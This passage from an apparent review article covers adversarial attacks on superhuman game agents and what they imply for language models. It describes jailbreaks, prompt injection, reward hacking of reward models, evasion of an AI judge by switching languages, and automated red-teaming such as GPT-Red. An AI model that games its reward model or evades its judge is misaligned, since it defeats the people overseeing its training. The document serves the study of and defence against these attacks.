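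For no-limit poker, researchers turned to local best response, a test that requires less computation. The attacker looks a short way ahead and estimates the value of later play with a simple hand-written rule. Its winnings are a valid lower bound on exploitability, but they depend heavily on which bet sizes it considers. In one case, its winnings against the same fixed policy ranged from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). In another case, the result ranged from a loss of 867 to a gain of 46, where the loss means only that the attacker failed to find a weakness.

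Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. Their approximate best response method freezes the agent and trains an AlphaZero-style network and search against it, using the agent's own policy to predict its moves. In Go this works much like the adversarial search used against KataGo. In poker, the search also has to guess the agent's cards, so it starts each playout by drawing them from the probabilities that the agent's policy implies. Suppose the agent is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, and bets 90% of the time with a king and 30% with a queen. After a bet, the probability of a king is

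0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

so about three playouts in four give the agent a king.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method on simple policies whose true exploitability is known. The table gives the results for limit hold'em in thousandths of a big blind per hand, summed over the two seats.

| Policy under attack | Local best response | Approximate best response | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always fold** | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
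| **Always call** | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| **Play at random** | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Against the random player, the learned attacker found 90% of the possible winnings and the local test found 65%. These policies are very crude, though, and the shortfall could be larger against a strong agent that makes serious mistakes only in rare positions.

The team also attacked DeepMind's private replica of AlphaZero at Go. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. They estimate that with 800 visits the replica plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. If the players alternated colours, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.40 without search and 0.15 with 800 visits.

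However, an attacker could win 65% of its games by being somewhat better at Go overall. The lower bound holds either way, but the win rate alone does not show that the victim has a specific blind spot like KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

### Strong play in games with known solutions

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on two games that are too large for a person to master but small enough for a computer to solve. It checked every move against an exact solver.

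One was Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, which starts with a rectangle of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The solver gives each position s a Grundy number:

g(s) = mex{g(s′) : s′ is reachable from s in one move}

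where mex is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is missing from the set. A player who has to move at g = 0 will lose against perfect play. From any other position, the correct move is one that leaves the opponent at 0. When only the poisoned square remains, g = 0. A row of two squares can become that position, so its number is mex{0} = 1, and the player to move wins by taking the other square.

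The agents played 60 games against themselves in each setting, and Kong and colleagues also tested them on positions reached by random moves.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games without a mistake** | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| **Correct moves in those games** | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| **Correct moves in random positions** | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

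On both Chomp boards, the agent's first move was wrong in every game. The first player can always force a win in Chomp, and there are no draws, so a perfect opponent would have won all of those games. In the games on square boards that Kong and colleagues show, the agent found the correct move whenever there was one. Square boards have an easy solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a similarly simple rule for rectangles.

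The games also show how self-play can reinforce a mistake. In 814 Connect Four positions, the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but won from 117 of them (14%) because the opponent also made a mistake. AlphaZero learns to value positions from the results of its games, so each of those wins trained the network to rate a lost position as good.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's correct moves to the training. The new agent played all 60 of its games on the 10 × 11 Chomp board without a mistake, but it still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. So an agent can play perfectly against itself and still make mistakes in positions that an adversary could steer it towards. In Connect Four, the extra training raised the share of correct moves only to 84.9%, and every game still contained a mistake. Go has no solver that could supply correct moves for this kind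 of training.

Kong and colleagues measured agreement with a solver and did not train an attacker. The Connect Four figures may understate the agent's skill, because the solver ranks quicker wins higher and some moves marked wrong may still have preserved a win. An agent that gets more than half its Chomp moves wrong is probably further from mastering its game than KataGo is from mastering Go.

### Training against a population

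Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against only one adversary, and a new one beat it. In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave suspected that the training had lacked variety. They trained victims against a population of opponents in two simple simulated games, then attacked them with newly trained adversaries. The attacks could still succeed, but they took more training than attacks on ordinary self-play victims, and larger populations gave more protection.

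A population also takes more computing power. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) studied fictitious play in racing and other games with continuous movement. They note in *DiffFP* that each new member adds less as the population grows. When computing power is limited, developers have to stop training each member early, which fills the population with weak opponents.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a more systematic way to build a population:

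1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
2. Calculate a Nash equilibrium of that matrix, which is a mixture of the existing policies.
3. Train a new policy to beat the mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper next. The equilibrium between the two is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. With all three present, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process stops.

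If step 3 always finds a true best response, PSRO can stop only at an equilibrium of the full game. In a large game, a learning algorithm has to search for that response and may miss a winning one, as happened when Gleave and colleagues trained the runner's normal opponent further.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. The main agents trained against these exploiters, one another and earlier versions. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, which is strong evidence of skill in ordinary play. The exploiters served the same purpose as an adversarial policy, but because the main agents learned from playing them, their results against the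 exploiters don't show how they would do against a new attacker.

### New attackers in a fighting game

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran that test on smaller versions of these methods. They trained agents to play the fighting game *Street Fighter II* from the screen image, with both players controlling Ryu. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it with PPO, which had also trained the robots' adversaries.

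The table gives separate figures for agents that start on the left and right of the screen. In independent learning, two agents learn against each other, and in the two-timescale version they learn at different speeds. The Elo ratings come from matches among the agents and the game's computer-controlled opponents.

| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | New exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
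|---|---|---|
| **Built-in opponent only** | – | 99% / 99% |
| **Independent learning** | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| **Two-timescale learning** | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| **Fictitious self-play** | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| **PSRO** | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| **League** | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| **Game's own computer player** | 1395 / 1541 | – |

The league's left-side agent was rated about 600 points above the one from fictitious self-play, but a new exploiter beat the league agent almost as easily. The differences between methods in the last column are also small compared with the variation across three training runs, which was up to five percentage points.

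Li and colleagues' league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side. At one stage of training, the left-side main agent was beating every right-side agent in the league except the opposing main agent. Like the Go program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence, it had learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. But a human player who stayed in a defensive posture and timed low kicks well beat the agents fairly consistently.

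These results are limited evidence about the methods at their best because the agents were not very good. Only the league's left-side agent was rated above the computer player on its side, whereas AlphaStar trained on a far larger scale and started by imitating human games. The evidence is also limited because Li and colleagues attacked single agents, while the theory behind PSRO and fictitious play guarantees safety only for a mixture of agents. But a developer who releases only the highest-rated agent gives up that protection, so the test is still relevant to how people use such systems.

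### Minimising regret

The nearly unexploitable poker strategy came from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Regret is how much more a player would have won by always choosing a particular action than by playing as it did. If xₜ and yₜ are the two players' strategies in round t, the total regret for action a after T rounds is

R_T(a) = Σₜ [u(a, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)]

where u is the first player's average payoff. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock in the first round and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, which is one point better, and scissors would have won, which is two points better. The player therefore chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3 in the next round.

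CFR makes this calculation at every decision point, giving more weight to points that chance and the opponent's play are likely to reach. If R₁ and R₂ are the largest total regrets of the two players after T rounds, then

exploitability of the average strategy ≤ (R₁ + R₂) / T

The total regrets grow more slowly than T, so the bound shrinks towards zero. In 2015 a University of Alberta team used a faster version, CFR+, to compute a strategy for two-player limit hold'em. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it on average. That calculation is exact and covers every possible opponent, so no newly trained adversary could win more on average.

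The method does not transfer easily to the other games that researchers have attacked. Karthikeyan and Pant say that extending it to complex games with continuous actions, such as the simulated robot games, is an open problem. In games with too many positions to visit, programs have to combine it with approximations that weaken the guarantee.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes one such program, Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess. In this game, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and picks a few hundred at random. It then builds a small game from them, uses a variant of CFR+ to approximate an equilibrium, and extends the game tree until its time runs out.

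Obscuro departs from the theory in several ways. It discards positions on the assumption that neither player needs to consider them, although Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that some of them could matter. The convergence proof for its equilibrium method covers the average strategy, but Obscuro uses the latest one. It also randomises among at most three moves, because this improved its results.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and also beat the top-ranked human player, which is good evidence that it is superhuman in the usual sense. KataGo had a similar record before anyone trained an adversary against it.

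### Regularised learning in Stratego

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, through a modified form of self-play. To avoid the cycles of ordinary self-play, DeepNash charges each player a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which softens the player's reaction to its latest opponent. In a one-move game, the best reply then becomes

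π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(u(a) / η)

where u(a) is the payoff of action a, π_ref is the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

Rock, paper and scissors have average payoffs of 0, 0.4 and −0.4 against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 60% of the time, so the ordinary best response is always to play paper. With an even mixture as the reference and η = 0.4, the best response becomes rock 24% of the time, paper 67% and scissors 9%. These milder reactions let the two players converge instead of cycling. DeepNash then makes the policy they have reached the new reference and repeats the process, which moves the point where they converge towards an equilibrium of the original game.

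The convergence proof assumes exact updates, but DeepNash approximates them with a neural network because the game is far too large for exact calculation. The main practical evidence that DeepNash is hard to exploit is that it won 84% of its matches against strong human players on the Gravon website in 2022. As with AlphaStar, those matches do not show how well a new attacker could do after millions of games against the frozen network.

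### When both players want the same thing

All of these methods are for zero-sum games, where hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. In a cooperative game, an adversary can hurt its partner just by refusing to work, and no partner can prevent this. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* calls this self-sabotage and illustrates it with a small game like the one below, where both players receive the same payoff. The victim chooses the row and the adversary chooses the column.

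| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing from the experience. The proposed remedy is to allow only rational adversaries, whose policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the partner could have:

there is a partner policy π′ such that π_adversary ∈ BR(π′)

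where BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. This rules out E, which is never the best choice. It allows C, which is best with a partner who plays A, and D, which is best with one who plays B. If the victim always plays A, the adversary will choose D and hold the payoff to 0. The victim can protect itself by playing A and B half the time each, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because an adversary that minimises the victim's reward is already playing a best response to the victim.

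It is hard to impose this condition on a neural network directly. Rational Policy Gradient adds a third agent, the manipulator, which serves as the adversary's training partner. The adversary tries only to do well with the manipulator, so it never has a reason to sabotage the game. The manipulator chooses its own behaviour so that what the adversary learns will work badly with the victim. Leaving out step sizes, the two updates are

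θ′ = θ + ∇_θ U(θ, θ_M)

θ_M ← θ_M − ∇_θM U_victim(θ_victim, θ′)

where θ, θ_M and θ_victim are the weights of the adversary, the manipulator and the victim. The first line works out what the adversary would learn from its next step with the manipulator. The second changes the manipulator so that this step would do the victim more harm. The manipulator plays no part after training.

The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the victim. Otherwise, the pair might do badly only because the adversary had never trained with an agent like the victim, the same complication that arose with the robots.

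This attack found a partner with whom an Overcooked agent lost nearly all of its usual score. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but its new partner went anticlockwise. Both directions are sensible, so the agent can learn from the failure. By contrast, an earlier method for finding partners with different styles produced cooks that blocked the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish.

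The researchers also compared attacks in a game where two agents earn a reward by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other. In the ordinary attack, the adversary collected nothing, which reduced every victim's score to 0 and so didn't distinguish robust agents from fragile ones. The basic rational attack lowered a self-play agent's score only from 0.98 to 0.96. A second rational attack, which searched for partners with whom the victim did badly but another trained agent did well, cut the same agent's score to 0.16. A victim trained against this second type of rational adversary still scored 0.84. If the researchers had run only the basic rational attack, the self-play agent would have looked like the more robust of the two.

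## What do these results say about language models and other capable systems?

Citing the failed defences in Go, Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot make a strongly superhuman program robust in a self-contained game with fixed rules, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications. These include language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents. Attackers already exploit these models in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

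### Is Go really the easier case?

The argument depends on Go favouring the defender, and Tseng and colleagues give several reasons to think it does. Go programs outplay people by a huge margin, while language models and image classifiers had no comparable lead in 2024. An attacker can choose only among a few hundred legal moves in Go, but can send a language model any text. Go is also adversarial, so a program that trains to play well is already training against an opponent that tries to beat it. A perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, whereas some research on image classifiers suggests that robustness can conflict with accuracy on ordinary images.

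Some of these advantages are smaller in practice. The victim that went through nine rounds of attack and defence became weaker at ordinary Go, although a perfect player would face no trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength. Go also allows a few hundred moves per turn, which lead to far more positions than any training run can cover.

In other respects Go was harder to defend. The attackers had a frozen copy of their victim and could query it without limit, whereas a company that offers a language model over the internet can restrict queries, block suspicious users and replace the model. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes several layers of safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still faces others. It also describes automated testing that continues while the model is in use. A language model can refuse a request or ask a person to approve an action, but a Go program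 has to choose a move or pass. Language models also learn from a wide variety of human writing, while KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games.

These protections have limits too. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can attack a private copy for as long as they like, and an attack found that way may work on other models, as the cyclic attack worked on other Go programs. In a 2023 online discussion of the Go results, one participant doubted that a company would notice an automated search for attacks among the billions or trillions of words its model processes every day.

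KataGo's developers had not designed it to withstand deliberate attacks, so its first defeats might have been due more to this lack of preparation than to the difficulty of defending it. The later defences also failed, which makes that explanation less likely, although Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible. The results in Go show that a system can beat every human in normal play without being hard to exploit. But making a Go program robust is not easier in every respect than making a language model robust, so these results cannot establish how robust language models will be.

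### A curiosity, or obvious all along?

In the 2023 discussion, Adam Gleave recalled that when he started the Go project, several people told him he was wasting his time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. Most people on both sides were very confident. This was his impression from conversations, and he regretted not having done even an informal survey.

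Before the experiments, Gleave thought a weakness probably existed but was unsure how hard it would be to find. The attack had to beat tree search as well as the network, and search would find the right move if it could run forever. Studies had also found that more training data made image classifiers harder to fool. After the experiments, he lowered his estimate of how much robustness improves with scale.

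The participants in the discussion were similarly split. One called the cyclic attack a curiosity that exploited a specific type of network, and expected further training to remove it. Another replied that people who held this view should predict which systems would stop having such flaws, and when. This participant suggested that in 2015 many people would have said that attacks like those on image classifiers would never work on a vastly superhuman Go program.

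Later experiments went against the prediction that training would soon solve the problem. A transformer also lost to the attack, and a newly trained adversary beat KataGo even after KataGo had trained on ring positions for about 17 months. This was a limited test, though, because those positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's self-play games.

One participant, who had helped to exploit AlphaZero at a small version of Connect Four in 2018, found the result unsurprising. They asked when such failures would actually matter, and whether finding more of them would change anyone's mind. That is a reasonable challenge, but expecting neural networks to have flaws is not enough to predict that an amateur could learn to exploit this one, or that it would persist after repeated attempts to remove it.

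### When one AI system judges another

A language model can itself act as the attacker during training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that has learned from human ratings to predict how good an answer is. While the reward model stays fixed, the language model learns to produce answers that it scores highly, much as an adversary learns to beat a frozen victim. The team behind the cyclic attack argued in 2023 that the language model will therefore exploit the reward model's errors and earn high scores without doing what people want, which researchers call reward hacking.

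Developers usually limit how far a language model exploits errors in its reward model by penalising it for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under this penalty has the same form as DeepNash's in Stratego, with the reward model's score in place of the payoff and β as the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, nearly all the reference model's answers score 10, but one in 10,000 exploits a blind spot in the reward model and scores 20. The trained model gives such answers 1.5% of the time with β = 2 and 69% of the time with β = 1. A very rare error in the reward model can therefore dominate training when the penalty is a little too weak.

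Similar problems arise when a language model acts as the judge. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one to score an attack model that was supposed to write prompts. The attack model often wrote the harmful content itself instead, so the researchers added a fixed rule that scored such outputs zero. They also penalised the defending model for switching languages, which would have been an easy way to evade the judge.

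Larger reward models are not necessarily safer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), all from a family trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, made by humans or machines. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that inserted sentences into an answer worked better on larger models.

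Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that these blind spots were a serious problem. He argued that people will notice when a model starts to exploit its reward model, and their new ratings will correct the error. The model may then find another error, but people can correct that too. Weak reward models would therefore make training less efficient, because developers would have to collect ratings more often, but they would not create a separate danger. He thought that ordinary training on human ratings already copes well with such exploits, and that a similar argument applies to schemes in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. He also doubted that rewarding a model for an occasional exploit would much affect its behaviour elsewhere.

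Gleave mostly agreed about tasks where people can recognise a bad answer. At worst, he said, the model would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. However, he thought the extra data needed could be a major problem. If the number of ratings needed for a robust reward model grew in proportion to a task's complexity, the number needed for a vulnerable one might grow exponentially. Doubling the complexity would then square the number of ratings instead of doubling it. Where human ratings worked badly, companies would face commercial pressure to train on less reliable measures of success.

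The two disagreed more about tasks too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt's process of correction depends on someone noticing the error, which nobody can do on these tasks. Gleave suggested on Greenblatt's behalf that the overseer could learn to reply "I don't know" to inputs designed to fool it, leaving those cases to a slower, more careful procedure. He thought this might be considerably easier than making the overseer right about everything, but he also thought that detecting such inputs was still far from solved.

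The Go results offer some support for Gleave's concern, because KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses its ring of stones. KataGo's developers could at least see from the final score that the program was wrong, but developers would have no equivalent for a model doing tasks that nobody can check. Neither Gleave nor Greenblatt offered experiments on such tasks, so their disagreement remains largely theoretical.

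### Do larger models resist attacks better?

KataGo is tiny compared with language models. A participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that Go programs, with around 0.1 billion parameters, might be a thousand times too small to be robust. The estimate came from mathematical work suggesting that a network needs many more parameters to fit its data smoothly than just to fit it. With a smooth fit, small changes in the input never cause large changes in the output. The participant also assumed that Go is about as hard as a standard image-recognition task. The estimate is speculative, but if size is the main problem, larger language models should be noticeably harder to attack.

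Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using networks with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In the main attack, a program with full access to the network searched for ten tokens (words or parts of words) that would change the network's answer when added to the end of the text.

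Larger networks were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. The attack fooled the smallest network on almost 100% of film reviews, but fooled one with about 12 billion parameters on less than 20%. On spam, however, one network was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Training on the attacks worked much more reliably. On several tasks, it reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They also kept most of their protection when the attacker put the added text near the end instead of at the very end. Putting it at the beginning got around the defence for networks of every size, much as a new kind of ring got around KataGo's training.

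Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let D be the computation spent on training against attacks, and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly follow

A = k · Dˢ

with s below 1 for every network they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the spending on defence would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much. But k increased with the size of the network. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough network will eventually cost more than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers that are small by current standards.

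The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The larger model reduced what an attacker gained per unit of computation by a factor of 19.7 for an attack that requires a lot of computation, but by a factor of only 2.6 for one that requires little. Part of any such reduction occurs because larger models take more computation to query.

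Greater ability can even help the attacker. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that attacks written in meaningful language succeeded more often against larger models, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 between size and success for two of the methods. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at understanding and following instructions, including an attacker's. Training on more text made models more resistant to simple attacks but not to the more advanced ones.

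Results for image models look more encouraging. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the average failure rate, in per cent, of a model with x parameters to

141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(x)

so a tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points. But the average covers random noise, masks, added objects and various corrupted or stylised pictures. These are closer to the randomly moving robots than to an adversary trained against one victim, so the trend says little about how a larger model would cope with a determined attacker.

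### Does more thinking time help?

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Like a Go program's search, this lets a model spend more computation on a hard case without changing its weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) argue that this extra computation may make models more robust to attack, whereas making models larger has helped little or not at all. They varied how long two OpenAI models could think while under attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a different answer.

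On clearly defined tasks like this one, the attacks generally succeeded less often as thinking time increased, and in many cases almost never succeeded at the longest thinking times, even though the models had not been trained against them. On requests for harmful help, however, attackers could often find a wording that did not clearly break the rules, and more thinking did not reliably stop them. A model cannot reason its way to the right answer if the rules leave it unclear what that is. Clear rules are not sufficient either, since Go has them and search still corrected KataGo's misjudgement of rings only slowly.

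Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 openly available models. They varied each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model's resistance to injected instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a secret key rose from around 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

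The benefit disappeared when they judged the intermediate steps instead of the final answer. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one unwanted token is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, one model's reasoning was free of the injected instructions about 90% of the time with the shortest limit on reasoning length and less than 20% with the longest. An injected instruction that appears in the reasoning is not always a successful attack, because the model may mention it only to reject it. Its appearance matters more if an attacker can read a secret in the reasoning, or if the model can use tools while it is still thinking.

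How much a model gains from extra thinking may also depend on how robust it already was. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a model that takes both images and text. Extra thinking did little to protect the model from altered images until researchers trained the part that processes images to resist such changes. Extra thinking then helped significantly. Search in Go similarly depends on the quality of the underlying network.

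### Do models that train against each other become robust?

Language-model developers have also begun to use a form of self-play, in which one model learns to attack while another learns to resist. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model learned both roles. Its safety score improved by 17.33% more than that of a model trained against a fixed attacker. The researchers also tested it with three outside attack methods that adapt to their target, which is a better check than replaying the attacks from training.

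Bullwinkel and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders in turn. They rewarded the defender for answering harmless requests helpfully as well as for resisting attacks, because it could otherwise have learned to refuse everything. The defender became competitive with those from earlier methods, but the attacker increasingly relied on a narrow range of attacks, and two published remedies did not solve this. The researchers warn that such a defender may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Similarly, all nine rounds of training adversaries in Go produced attacks on rings.

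The largest experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026), which trained an attack model with about as much computation as OpenAI spends on the final reinforcement-learning stage of a major model. GPT-Red may alter one item that the defender reads, such as a search result or a file. It can test and revise attacks on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task.

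The researchers had the attacker face a diverse group of defenders because, with only one, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender. In controlled experiments with self-play, later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, and the defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. Defenders trained through self-play also became more robust than those trained against a frozen attacker.

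OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding (using files and other tools to work on software) from training, and used these as further tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in one. With a grading error corrected, it also resisted every attack in a set written by people for a 2025 competition. It resisted 95.9% of attacks in one especially difficult class, compared with 5.2% for the earlier GPT-5.1.

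In the test closest to a new attack, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attempts. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition's scenarios. This is a harder test for GPT-5.6 than replaying old attacks, but GPT-Red's weights did not change in response to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished model, the step that defeated each defended version of KataGo.

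Such training had worked against OpenAI's earlier models. The company had trained each new model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, yet GPT-Red, which trained against models up to GPT-5.5, found working attacks on all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that other published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have also failed when attackers adapted to them. GPT-5.6 may be different, since its results are much better than its predecessors', but a low success rate for an attacker trained on older models cannot establish that.

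OpenAI has searched for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 in other ways. Its system card reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, nearly twice the number used to train the 2022 KataGo network, and the processors were faster. Few outside attackers could afford a search on that scale, and OpenAI keeps its automated attack models for internal use. But the Go attacks became much easier to use once someone had found them. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers against each new generation of models, which would eventually provide the missing test of GPT-5.6.
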